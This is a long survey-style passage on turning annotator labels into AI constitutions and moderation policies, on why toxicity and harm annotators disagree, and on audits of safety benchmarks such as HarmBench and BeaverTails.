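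Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), including two of the same researchers, point out in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a list of principles doesn't settle which one takes priority when two conflict. They kept the principles fixed and either let a language model read the whole list and decide or took a simple majority of the principles' separate votes. The two procedures agreed only 73.4% of the time. On unseen pairs, the language model matched 64.5% of labels and the majority vote matched 60.7%. Clifford and colleagues attribute part of the model's advantage to its own preferences, which fill gaps in the list. When they rewrote weak principles using examples of where each had failed, the model's advantage shrank to about one percentage point.

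### Describing annotators and governing by their labels

Findeis and colleagues present their method mainly as a way to describe a dataset and expose its annotators' biases. Reconstructing the labels is the right test for that purpose. If annotators reward long answers, an accurate description has to include that. The researchers generated 400 candidate principles and tested some suspicious ones on about 13,000 pairs. Preferring the answer in a numbered list matched 73% of the AlpacaEval labels it applied to. Preferring neutrality over information matched 58% in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many countries, but only 41% in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots.

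The researchers also used the method to describe individuals and groups, with less evidence. For the two Chatbot Arena users, the gains in the table amount to about one pair for one user and half a pair for the other, scored on the same pairs that produced the constitutions. In the PRISM experiment, the researchers tried to explain why people born in one region ranked the model Mistral 7B unusually high. The recovered constitutions favoured concise answers. But the researchers had selected only pairs in which Mistral's answer won, so any trait that sets Mistral apart from its rivals would have matched the labels, whether or not people cared about it.

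The researchers say that a principle that fits the labels may not be one the annotators used, and that quite different constitutions may fit equally well. A constitution with no biased principles also does not prove that the data are free of bias, because the 10% cut-off alone would hide a prejudice that affects few pairs. On a platform where 3% of comments are harassment, the same cut-off would discard any principle that applied only to harassment.

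A description becomes a problem when someone adopts it as the rule. *MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes rules for marking private information in documents. One language model applies the current rules, others propose an addition, edit or deletion after looking at the errors, and the program keeps the change only if the match with the labels improves. It therefore rejects every correction to a mislabelled case, like the drafter in the previous section. The method treats the labels as the definition of what is private, which is partly reasonable, since organisations define privacy differently and may have no other record of their definition. On legal documents it reached an F1 of 67.3%, compared with 57.3% for the best ready-made tool.

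Some of the learned rules are strange as privacy rules. One rule for medical records is to mark specific types of heart failure as private but leave generic conditions unmarked. A patient might well object to the disclosure of either. The rule looks more like a description of what annotators marked than a standard for privacy, so a hospital that adopted it would be copying the annotators' habits.

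### Adding reasons and values

A label alone often fits several principles. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two answers politely ask for clarification, and the annotator prefers the longer one. A program that saw only the label might infer that the annotator likes detail. The annotator's written reason is that the shorter answer, which asks the user to rephrase in English, seemed dismissive.

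Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, therefore draws on two further sources. It derives some principles from the reasons annotators gave for their choices, and others from PRISM participants' statements about how AI should behave in general. The program still ranks the first kind by how well they predict the labels. The general statements have no labels, so it ranks clusters of similar statements by how closely the statements in each cluster resemble one another, as a rough sign of consensus. Half of the final ten principles come from each source.

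Bell and colleagues showed 51 people the new constitution alongside one from the inverse method, and 41 personally preferred the new one. On moral grounding, 43 chose the new one, 2 chose the other, and 6 called it a tie. The inverse method's constitution was almost entirely about style, with principles such as using clear structure and giving detailed answers. It contained nothing about avoiding harm, probably because the labels came from ordinary requests in which harm seldom arose. Only 2.5% of the annotators' reasons touched on safety, compared with 10.7% of the general statements. A constitution could reproduce every label in such a dataset and still give no guidance about a dangerous request.

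The survey compared complete constitutions, so it can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the general values. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, they showed little preference, though the inverse method's principles had slightly higher average ratings. People seem to have valued the range of the whole list. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also warns that approval is limited as evidence, because people may agree with an abstract principle without a settled view on it, and may respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". Bell and colleagues call their constitutions candidates that the people affected should discuss and ratify before use.

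### Choosing principles before or without the labels

Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, began with 185 existing principles from sources including Anthropic's constitution, public proposals and psychological research. They gave Llama 3 8B one principle at a time and counted how often it chose the same answer as people in 1,800 conversations. The average was 57.8%. The lowest scores, around 51%, included principles against giving medical or financial advice. These principles have little bearing on most conversations, but the model had to choose an answer anyway, so their low scores don't show that they are bad.

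Wording also affected the scores. The odds of matching people's choices were 27% higher for positive principles, such as choosing the most reliable answer, than for negative ones, such as choosing the least unreliable. The pattern reversed when Kyrychenko and colleagues trained a model on the 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution. A separate model compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. It chose the trained model's answers in 62.7% of comparisons on a negative principle about avoiding aggression, but in only 28.7% on a positive one about universal equal rights. The judge was a small model, so the exact figures may not carry over to others. But a model trained on a principle may follow it poorly even if the principle matches people's choices well when a model uses it to judge answers.

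*C3AI* also selects principles without human labels. The program records which answer each principle favours, links principles that tend to favour the same answers, and keeps a few stable, distinct principles from the resulting groups. This reduced the 58 principles to 15. A model trained on the 15 was better than one trained on all 58 at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training (0.679 against 0.580), and slightly worse at refusing misuse (0.688 against 0.700). The method condenses the original list, so if the list as a whole is mistaken, the shorter version will be too. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) instead selects constitutions by how stable and productive simulated societies of AI agents are under them.

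In each of three rounds, the policy-writing program of Wu and colleagues writes search queries, turns the web results into short rules, removes duplicates and sorts the rules into sections. Apart from a few validation examples, the labels are used only to score the finished policy. Agreement with the labels is therefore more informative than it would be if the program had fitted its rules to them, although web pages and annotators can share misconceptions.

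A good score for the whole policy doesn't show that each rule in it is sound. The program derived one rule, that sexual messages often use "I" less and "you" more, from a newspaper article about sex offenders. It based another, that violent messages may contain innocent idioms, on a page that discussed "kill two birds with one stone". With Llama as the reader, the drafted policy on violence still scored about six points higher than the bare definition.

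Wu and colleagues also tested the program on advertisements at the company Taboola, replacing one section of the expert-written policy at a time. For exploitative images, F1 was 0.793 without the section, 0.908 with the program's version and 0.920 with the experts'. For misleading financial claims, F1 was 0.500, 0.597 and 0.833. The researchers explain that the financial section depends on the company's own compliance language and disclaimers, which web searches can't recover. The labels record whether an advertisement complies with the company's policy, so the experts' text had an advantage. The program's lower score gives the company good reason to reject the drafted financial section if it wants to keep its present standard, but it is much weaker evidence about whether that section would protect customers from misleading claims.

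### What unseen cases can and can't catch

Researchers usually guard against overfitting by writing the rules from one part of the data and scoring them on another, held-out part. One Chatbot Arena constitution that was scored on the pairs it came from included a principle about giving context for the word "plagiarism", which is unlikely to help with other questions. On a larger scale, Clifford and colleagues chose the principles whose majority vote best matched the training labels, and found that the vote matched 69.5% of those labels and 60.7% of new ones.

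Held-out data also give some protection against label errors, provided the errors have no pattern. Suppose again that 150 of the platform's 1,000 labels are wrong. A program writes a policy from 500 of the comments, and the platform scores it on the other 500. If the errors are random, about 75 fall in each half, and learning the first 75 doesn't help predict the others. A policy that judges every comment correctly scores about 85% on the second half, and no other policy can be expected to beat it.

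Now suppose that all 150 errors arose because moderators cleared every message in a pile-on, like the forty unkind messages to one teenager. The program can learn from the first half that such messages are allowed. Its policy then scores 100% on the second half, while the flawless policy still scores 85%. The reversed AlpacaEval labels are an extreme case, since labels were reversed in both the training pairs and the test pairs.

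Testing against other people's labels can expose some of these patterns. When Findeis and colleagues applied the first PRISM group's constitutions to the second group's labels, agreement was 37.9%, well below the 57.1% that GPT-4o reached with no constitution. The first group's principles did not hold for everyone, but the comparison can't show which group, if either, a specification should follow.

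## How much do annotators of toxicity and harm disagree, and why?

Several annotators usually contribute to each old label, and they often disagree about toxic or harmful content. *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (Piot, Otero and colleagues, 2025) counts how often three annotators gave the same answer in three hate speech datasets. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines one of these datasets, HateXplain, with its original three labels. *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses tweets that five trained annotators had judged.

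| Dataset | Items | Annotators per item | Possible labels | All annotators agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETESTS (Spanish) | 9,906 | 3 | hate, not hate | 87% |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 9,133 | 3 | hate, not hate | 70% |
| HateXplain, two labels | 20,109 | 3 | hate, not hate | 69% |
| HateXplain, three labels | 15,383 | 3 | hate, offensive, normal | 51% |
| MD-Agreement (tweets) | 10,753 | 5 | offensive, not offensive | 42% |

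These percentages depend partly on how the researchers counted. Piot and colleagues treated "offensive" as "not hate", so HateXplain annotators who had split between "offensive" and "normal" are counted as agreeing. Larger panels are also less likely to be unanimous. If only three of the five annotators had judged each tweet, all three would have agreed on about 57% of tweets.

Agreement also depends on the question annotators are asked. In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) used 300 TikTok posts that the platform had removed around a German state election. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa, was 0.81 for whether a post was political and 0.48 for whether it was intolerant. Carelessness is a poor explanation for such a large gap on the same posts.

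Expertise doesn't remove the disagreement either. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had three people judge whether each Reddit comment might be toxic. Experts annotated the English and Dutch comments, with kappas of 0.35 and 0.32. Students annotated the comments in the other four languages, with kappas of 0.32 to 0.60.

### Four causes and their remedies

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, distinguish disagreement that shrinks when annotators get more time, context or expertise from disagreement that would remain anyway. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, sort the causes of disagreement into carelessness, ambiguity, missing information and the annotators' outlook. Grouping the causes by what would fix them helps when testing a specification.

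Some disagreement comes from slips of attention. DICES is a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. Its creators flagged 19 of the raters for signs of carelessness, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same answers. Collecting more votes works well against occasional slips. If three annotators each mislabel 10% of comments, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%.

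Voting helps less when many annotators misunderstand the task in the same way. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that some DICES raters marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. In *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 637 annotators rated AI-generated images and left 5,372 comments. The instructions were to concentrate on the image, but many annotators also judged the text prompt behind it. "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is", one wrote. Others took a distorted face as a sign of pain. Clearer instructions would help, and a separate question about the prompt might too.

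**Some text is ambiguous or lacks context.** *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) describes recordings that annotators struggled to judge. They couldn't tell whom or what a Spanish speaker was calling a monster, or whether another speaker was using a racial slur as an insult or as a word the group had reclaimed. Some speakers seemed to be quoting or reading aloud, one of them from the Bible. After the first round, annotators agreed unanimously on 66% of recordings. The remedy is to give annotators the surrounding conversation. If nobody has it, the correct label is "can't tell", which most datasets don't offer.

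Annotators can disagree because a rule is vague. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy against "offensive language" that leaves unclear whether a teacher may quote it. In DICES, some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of rejecting a harmful remark, and others objected when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. Experts labeled both kinds of reply safe, but the policy hadn't clearly settled either case. More context wouldn't have helped these raters, who could already see the whole exchange, so someone had to decide what the policy meant and write it down.

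Annotators can disagree because their values or experience differ. In *DisaBench* (2026), four annotators rated prompts for harm to disabled people. They ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order, but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, and each gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own disability. Their average kappa was 0.31 when they judged whether a model's answer was harmful or safe. It was only 0.09 for answers that expressed pity, while physical harm was among the categories with the most agreement. The annotators seem to have agreed on which harms are worse but disagreed on where harm begins. A clearer definition of pity could make their labels more consistent, but someone would still have to decide where harm begins and for whom.

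In practice the last two causes, ambiguous policies and differences in values, overlap. Oesterling and colleagues treat the objection to changing the subject as a sign of an ambiguous policy, but treat a similar objection as a difference in values when it divides generations. In the conversation that divided generations, a user claimed the Earth was flat, and the chatbot replied kindly about the wonders of nature and asked about Mount Everest. Millennials considered the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the two causes overlap because clarifying a vague phrase usually means choosing between values.

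### What a majority vote conceals

A three-to-two vote doesn't show why the annotators disagreed, so a drafter can't tell from it whether to retrain them, show them more context, amend the rule or reconsider whose view should decide. Researchers have tried several ways to identify the cause of a disagreement.

One way to find out why annotators disagree is to ask them to look again. Schouten and colleagues had their English annotators review 47 comments on which they had agreed about the basic questions, including toxicity, but often not about what the comment implied. Simple errors accounted for 2% to 21% of comments, depending on the question. Often the differing answers were compatible. For example, one comment linked an earthquake in Turkey to President Erdoğan's politics. One annotator recorded a statement about harm to Muslim Turks and the others recorded criticism of Erdoğan, but all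 three accepted that the comment implied both. Once errors were corrected and compatible answers counted as agreement, the annotators agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. However, the sample is small and excludes comments whose toxicity was in dispute.

HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at posts that some annotators called hate speech and others merely offensive. For 58% of the pairs of annotators who chose different labels, at least half of the words that either annotator highlighted were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Annotators who overlooked part of a post would probably highlight different words, so differing thresholds for hate speech better explain much of this disagreement. But two people can notice the same slur and still misunderstand the sentence around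 it. The researchers accept that, with only three annotators per post, they can't rule out misreading in any particular case.

Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each annotator's working rule from their labels. Their program records which concepts appear in each text, such as a weapon or a refusal by the chatbot, and finds simple combinations that predict when the annotator will label a text unsafe. In a test, they told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the program recovered the difference. The method can reveal that an annotator consistently penalises harmful users, but not whether the annotator misread the instructions or thought that a harmful user makes the whole conversation unsafe.

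*ToxiSight* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten professional moderators who labelled 60,000 lines of game chat with a tool that tracked hesitation and revision. The moderators revised similar shares of the labels in the category "Controversial" (72%) and for life-threatening threats (75%), but they revised the first quickly and the second slowly. Yang and colleagues conclude that the definition of "Controversial" had failed, whereas threats were hard to interpret. That reading is plausible, and a policy writer could use it to decide which definition to repair first. But quick revisions could also mean that the initial labels were obviously wrong, so the writer would still need to read some of the cases. The moderators reported less stress when they could express uncertainty, and the share of work they completed rose from 60% to 95%.

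### Annotators' identities and beliefs

Much of the earlier research looked at who the annotators were. Zhang and colleagues' survey describes a study in which people from 50 countries rated how hateful the same comments were, and their ratings differed by country. The survey also covers work by Kumar and colleagues (2021), who linked people's attitudes toward filtering toxic content to their background, experience of harassment and views on technology. Sap and colleagues (2022), among others, connected differences in labels to annotators' social and political attitudes. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) describes a study of news comments in which African American and LGBTQ raters found the comments more toxic than a control group did.

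Most datasets have too few annotators per item to examine such differences, so DICES was designed to have more. Its creators recruited US raters in roughly equal numbers from twelve combinations of age group and ethnicity. The dataset contains conversations in which users deliberately tried to provoke harmful replies from a chatbot. Each rater answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply in every conversation. Trust and safety experts, who usually write safety guidelines, supplied a separate gold label.

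Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, removed the 19 flagged raters and compared the other 104 with the experts. On 34% of conversations, the majority of raters disagreed with the expert label. The raters said "safe" and the experts "unsafe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%.

Some of the gap came from knowledge of the policy. In one conversation, a user talked cheerfully about Fourth of July fireworks and the chatbot joined in. The experts marked it as unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods, which an ordinary rater would be unlikely to guess. In another, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied that it would be there when the user returned. This was called unsafe by 71% of Black raters, 70% of Latine raters, 59% of Asian raters and 44% of White raters, so a majority vote would have labelled it unsafe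 in every group except the White raters.

Identity is still a weak guide to how a person will label most conversations. On a scale similar to kappa, agreement with the experts was between 0.16 and 0.23 for every ethnic, age and gender group. In the study of image comments, women rated images as more harmful to themselves than men did, at 0.98 against 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 4. Many of the images sexualised women, but the gap stayed almost the same when the researchers removed the sexual and gender-related images, so the difference was more than a reaction to seeing one's own group.

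### How models do on split cases

Muhumuza and colleagues tested whether a classifier could learn to handle disputed posts if it had better information about the dispute. They trained BERT, a small, older language model, on HateXplain in three ways. The first version learned from majority labels. The second learned from the proportion of votes for each label, so a two-to-one vote for hate became 67% hate. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged these outputs to classify each post. They scored all three versions against the majority label.

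| Training method | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, split posts | Accuracy, split posts with majority "offensive" | Average confidence in errors between hate and offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 45.4% | 0.71 |
| Proportions | 80.2% | 57.7% | 46.2% | 0.65 |
| One output per annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 24.5% | 0.50 |

Overall accuracy was about 69% for each version, but that figure doesn't show the difference between unanimous and split posts. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no training method can repair the labels afterwards, and that annotation has to change. They suggest using a graded scale of harm and recruiting annotators from the communities the posts target, with pay and support because the work can be distressing.

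The result is weaker evidence against recording disagreement than it may seem. When the majority said "hate", a model gets no credit for correctly learning that one annotator in three would say "offensive". Averaging the separate outputs also discards much of what the model learned about individuals, as the researchers acknowledge. The version with one output per annotator was less confident when it was wrong, which would help a platform decide which posts to send for human review.

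How much the disagreement matters also depends on the policy. Annotators split on 950 posts in the test set. For 405 of these, they disagreed only about whether the post was "hate" or "offensive". For the other 545, they disagreed about whether it was either. A platform that prohibits both can ignore the first group of disputes, which raises its share of unanimous posts from about half to about 71%.

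Large language models show the same drop. Lu and colleagues, in their study of tweets, asked twelve models from 2023 and 2024 whether each tweet was offensive, without giving them examples. GPT-4o matched the majority on 94% of unanimous tweets, 81% of four-to-one splits and 60% of three-to-two splits. One of the five annotators, picked at random, would match the majority on 100%, 80% and 60%. GPT-4o therefore did about as well as a single annotator on the split tweets, and its low score there reflects the annotators' disagreement more than the model's ability.

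When the researchers varied the setting that controls randomness, a model usually repeated its verdict, even on tweets that had divided the annotators. A platform that runs one model several times will therefore get more consistent verdicts than a panel of people would give, but that consistency doesn't show that people would agree. The models also leaned towards "offensive". On tweets that three of five annotators had judged inoffensive, they agreed with the majority only 46% of the time.

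### Should a platform keep the disagreement or settle it?

Some researchers treat the variation as information worth keeping. Leonardelli and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, argue that unclear guidelines explain most disagreement in tasks such as labelling parts of speech, where an adjudicator can usually settle it. In judging offensive language, they regard subjectivity as part of the task and oppose forcing full agreement. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) found that for many tasks majority labels reflect some annotators' views better than others'. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, point out that this matters most when a statement targets a small group, because the people best placed to say whether it is offensive may be a small minority of the annotators and lose every vote.

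Two common ways to preserve disagreement among annotators are to store the distribution of votes in the dataset and to train a model to predict each annotator's labels separately, as Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) do in *Dealing with Disagreements*. Oesterling and colleagues also suggest adding each underrepresented group's extra grounds for "unsafe" to the majority's rule. Their method allows only grounds for prohibiting something, so every added group makes the combined policy stricter, and a community that considers its own slang harmless would gain nothing from being included.

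The opposing view is that when trained moderators disagree about a post, the rule has failed to decide it and needs more detail. A platform has to remove a post or leave it up, and its users can reasonably expect the same outcome whichever moderator reviews it. Röttger and colleagues' experiment supports this view, since annotators with detailed guidelines agreed far more often than those who gave their own opinions. *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement* (2025), a study of hate speech in Turkish tweets, describes a similar approach. The researchers revised the guideline as annotators ran into problems, then compared ways to resolve the remaining disagreements, from keeping only unanimously labelled tweets to weighted votes.

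But annotators can agree on what a rule prohibits and still disagree about whether it should be prohibited. The added sentence may only codify the majority's values, and once everyone applies it, the labels no longer show that anyone objected.

The choice changes what a new specification has to match. Suppose three of five annotators call the comment "Go home, you clown" toxic. Such votes are common. In Lu and colleagues' data, 41% of the 3,368 tweets that a majority called offensive had a three-to-two vote, and only 26% were unanimous. A new specification could be judged by any of the following comparisons.

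| Compared with | Rule says toxic | Rule says not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Match | Mismatch |
| Each annotator | Matches 3 of 5 | Matches 2 of 5 |
| Distribution of votes (squared error, lower is better) | (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 | (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 |
| Verdict after review | Depends on why they split | Depends on why they split |

The squared error is the Brier score, which Ruiz and colleagues use to compare a model's answers with the share of annotators who said yes. It suits a model meant to predict how people will react, but is much less suitable for judging a rule. When three of five annotators call a comment toxic, a rule so vague that its readers split the same way has an error of zero, while a clear rule can't do better than 0.16. A panel of five is also too small to give a precise estimate for the wider population. If the five were chosen at random, the share of that population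 who would call the comment toxic could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

A review would ask the two dissenters why they disagreed. If one pressed the wrong key, the majority label can stand. If they assumed the comment was banter between friends, someone needs to find the original conversation. If they thought "toxic" required a slur, the old instructions were unclear, and whether a comment is toxic was in any case a different question from whether the new rule prohibits it. If they understood the comment and the instructions but regarded the insult as part of ordinary argument, the people responsible for the rule have to decide, and they can see from the old vote whom they would be overruling.

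For the platform with 1,000 old verdicts, the difference can reverse the ranking of two drafts. Suppose annotators voted three to two for "toxic" on 100 of the comments. A strict draft prohibits all 100, a lenient one allows them all, and the drafts are otherwise identical. The strict draft scores ten percentage points higher against the majority labels, but only two points higher against the annotators' individual votes. If a review finds that 70 of the 100 comments should have stayed up, the lenient draft leads by four points.

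## Did the old annotators answer the question the new rule asks?

Annotators can be careful and unanimous but have answered a different question from the one that matters under the new rule. Suppose a platform once asked its moderators whether each comment contained an insult. All of them would have said yes to "Go home, you clown". If the new policy prohibits insults only when they are part of a sustained attack, a reader who applies it correctly will leave the comment up. That counts as a mismatch, although the label and the policy are both right.

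The difference is harder to spot when a rule is a list of features, such as threats and obscene language, and the annotators have recorded which ones each comment contains. The violations then seem to follow logically from their answers. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether inferring violations this way gives the same result as asking people directly if something breaks the rule.

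### Describing a case and judging it

The researchers invented four codes. An item breaks a code if it has any one of three features.

| Code | Prohibited features |
|---|---|
| Clothing in an office or school | High skin exposure, text or images on the clothes, short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High sugar content, a lot of fried food, less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
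| Dogs in an apartment building | Large size, poor grooming, aggressive appearance |
| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits, threats, obscene language |

For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 images or comments. Two separate groups labelled them, with 20 people per item in each group. The first group never saw the code. They recorded whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation whenever someone marked at least one as present. The second group read the code, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their decision. All the annotators came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

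The group that only described the items gave answers that amounted to violations more often. For each item, the researchers compared the share of such answers in the two groups. The average gap was about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and about 20 points for meals and dogs. Some of this gap is chance, since two random groups of 20 can easily differ by 10 points even when they answer the same question. The net gap is better evidence, because chance differences in opposite directions would cancel out. The describing group's rate was higher by up to 8 points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 features, people also reported the feature less often when they were judging violations.

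A 15-point gap can change many gold labels. If 60% of people describe a meal as having a prohibited feature but only 45% judge that it breaks the code, the majority label changes from "violation" to "no violation".

Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each item separately for a statistically significant difference between the groups. The share of items that showed one ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. It was 63% among contested meals, those on which at least 20% of the describing group disagreed with the rest. The 3.5% for comments is weak evidence, because the test can flag up to 5% of items by chance. So the effect on comments was real on average but small, and the researchers couldn't reliably say which comments it affected.

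An outfit can seem revealing for an office and ordinary for a party, so the researchers tested whether the describing group answered differently because it knew less about the situation. They asked a third group the same questions about features but added context, for example that the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting" or that the meals should be healthy. This group's answers still differed significantly from those of the people judging violations. For meals and dogs, the context made no significant difference. For comments, where the context was that a comment should be respectful, the share of items with a significant difference rose from about 4% to about 10%.

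Two other explanations also failed. It made no significant difference whether the researchers asked about violating the code or complying with it, or whether people gave their verdict before or after marking the features. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge, because a wrong finding of violation may harm someone, while a wrong description is only a factual mistake. They didn't test this, and it explains judgments about a dress code better than judgments about a plate of food. They had picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gap would probably be smaller on a random sample of posts.

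The researchers then trained small image and text classifiers on each set of labels and scored them on new items that people had judged directly against the code. The classifiers trained on descriptions were less accurate than those trained on direct judgments, and they found more violations than people did. The loss was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For comments, switching to direct judgments raised accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model, though results for comments varied a good deal between training runs.

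Which labels are right depends on what the rule is for. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct judgments as correct because the aim was to reproduce how people apply rules. The owner of the apartment building might reply that the code bans large dogs, that most people call this dog large, and that the judges were too lenient. Either view is defensible, but a test that mixes the two kinds of label will give misleading results about the rule. If the old labels record whether comments are obscene and the reader decides whether each one breaks the policy, a sound policy may look too lenient. Even detailed guidelines may not remove the problem. When Röttger and colleagues tested prescriptive annotation, the annotators decided whether a post met a definition of hate speech, not whether it broke a rule, so Balagopalan and colleagues class that version as a factual question.

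### Which part of the conversation does the label describe?

The groups in that experiment at least worked from the same list of features. Labels on chatbot conversations often come from annotators who had different definitions, or no published ones. HarmBench is a widely used set of harmful requests for testing whether a chatbot can be made to comply. Berlin and Swanda point out that it sorts the requests into seven named categories but gives no criteria for separating them, so users have to infer the boundaries from examples. Requests that other schemes would file under non-violent crime are spread across HarmBench's categories for illegal activity, cybercrime, chemical and biological harm, and copyright. No two published schemes would combine these categories in the same way.

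The choice of definition can change many labels. When one language model applied several definitions of non-violent crime to 392 HarmBench conversations, the definitions disagreed on 21% to 59% of them. For hate speech, which has a narrower and more settled meaning, definitions and human labels differed on no more than 2%. A specification that matches HarmBench's categories therefore matches boundaries that nobody wrote down. At least two popular tools for finding weaknesses in chatbots, Promptfoo and Garak, include HarmBench material, so the companies that use them inherit those boundaries.

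Even with a shared definition, annotators may have judged different things. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to help forge a prescription, and the chatbot refuses.

| Question | Correct label |
|---|---|
| Is the user's message harmful? | Yes |
| Was the user trying to do something harmful? | Yes |
| Is the chatbot's answer harmful? | No |
| Did the user get the chatbot to comply? | No |
| Does the exchange as a whole give the user harmful help? | No |

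A dataset that stores only "harmful" or "safe" for this exchange could correctly contain either label. Which one it contains can greatly affect a rule's score. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 exchanges contain a harmful request, and that the chatbot refused 150 of these and complied with 50. A rule that perfectly identifies harmful answers flags the 50. Against labels for the users' messages, its accuracy is 85% and its recall is only 25%. A bad rule that also flagged the 150 refusals would score 100% on both.

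Berlin and Swanda describe the opposite case, in which a user asks for a summary of a public forum thread where people are coordinating abuse against someone. The summary may contain harassing material even though the user meant no harm. They therefore label the user's intent and the content of the conversation separately. Different organisations may need different labels. The operator of a consumer chatbot may only want to keep harmful content from reaching people, while a company's security team may want a record of every harmful attempt, including those the chatbot refused.

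Annotators also need to know how much of the conversation to judge. "What time does she leave work?" is an ordinary question on its own, but alarming after ten messages of threats against a former partner. An annotator who sees only the last message and one who reads all eleven can give opposite labels and both be right. The number of categories available also affects the labels. Berlin and Swanda found that some annotators did not mark a conversation as non-violent crime because they thought financial harm fitted better, although it belonged in both categories.

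### An audit of safety benchmarks

Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (*CourtGuard*, 2026) ran into these differences when they tested a new moderation system of the same name. One language model argues that a chatbot's answer breaks a written policy, another defends the answer, and a third decides. The policy combined OpenAI's usage rules with a safety standard from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The researchers examined cases in which CourtGuard's verdict conflicted with a benchmark's label, and changed the label only when three human auditors all agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning.

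They report changing 14.67% of the labels they sampled from BeaverTails and 14.44% of those from ToxicChat, which works out to 22 of 150 and 39 of 270. They give no rates for the other datasets, but the scores before and after the audit imply that at least 96 of 1,785 labels changed overall. They also explain why each benchmark might conflict with their policy.

| Benchmark | What the original labels record | Expected source of conflict |
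|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Whether a question and answer, taken together, are harmful | Broad categories such as controversial topics, and annotators who agreed only 82% of the time |
| ToxicChat | Whether a real exchange is toxic, and whether the user attempted a jailbreak | Labels that reflect the user's aim when the chatbot refused or its answer is missing |
| HarmBench | Whether an attack produced a clear instance of the harmful behaviour | Partial help, and answers that open with a refusal and then comply |
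| WildGuard | Three separate labels, for a harmful message, a harmful answer and a refusal | Loss of information when the three become one verdict |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Whether the answer avoids adding to the risk | Neutral facts that could still help someone do harm, and overlapping categories |
| XSTest | Whether a chatbot should answer a prompt that may only sound dangerous | Few conflicts, mostly over prompts that are safe but sensitive |
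| JailJudge | Whether the answer breaks a stated policy | Few conflicts, because the policy resembles the auditors' own |

In some of the changes, the old and new labels clearly answer different questions. An empty answer can't help anyone do harm, so it is safe under the auditors' policy, while ToxicChat's label may correctly record that the user's message was toxic. The researchers accept that a changed label doesn't mean the benchmark was wrong, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the changes as removing "label noise", which treats a difference of purpose as an error.

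Other changes do look like corrections. Of two BeaverTails answers originally labelled unsafe, one explained what foxglove is and warned that it can be toxic, and the other explained whether a pellet gun hurts more than a BB gun. The researchers attribute most of the BeaverTails changes to its practice of judging question and answer together and to its different categories. But the foxglove answer is just as harmless when read with its question, so the annotators seem more likely to have reacted to the topic. In HarmBench, the mistakes were harmful answers labelled safe, including one that gave chemicals and steps for making fentanyl.

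At least one change is doubtful. A user asked for detailed instructions for finding chop shops (places where thieves break up stolen cars) in Los Angeles. The chatbot suggested contacting the police and the motor vehicle department and checking with junkyards and towing companies. HarmBench labeled the answer "safe", but the auditors changed the label to "unsafe" because the answer gave practical guidance for finding such places. Advice to contact the police is of little use to a car thief. If the policy prohibits that answer, the mismatch with the original label was a reason to reconsider the policy, and the auditors removed this evidence of a possible problem with the policy when they changed the label.

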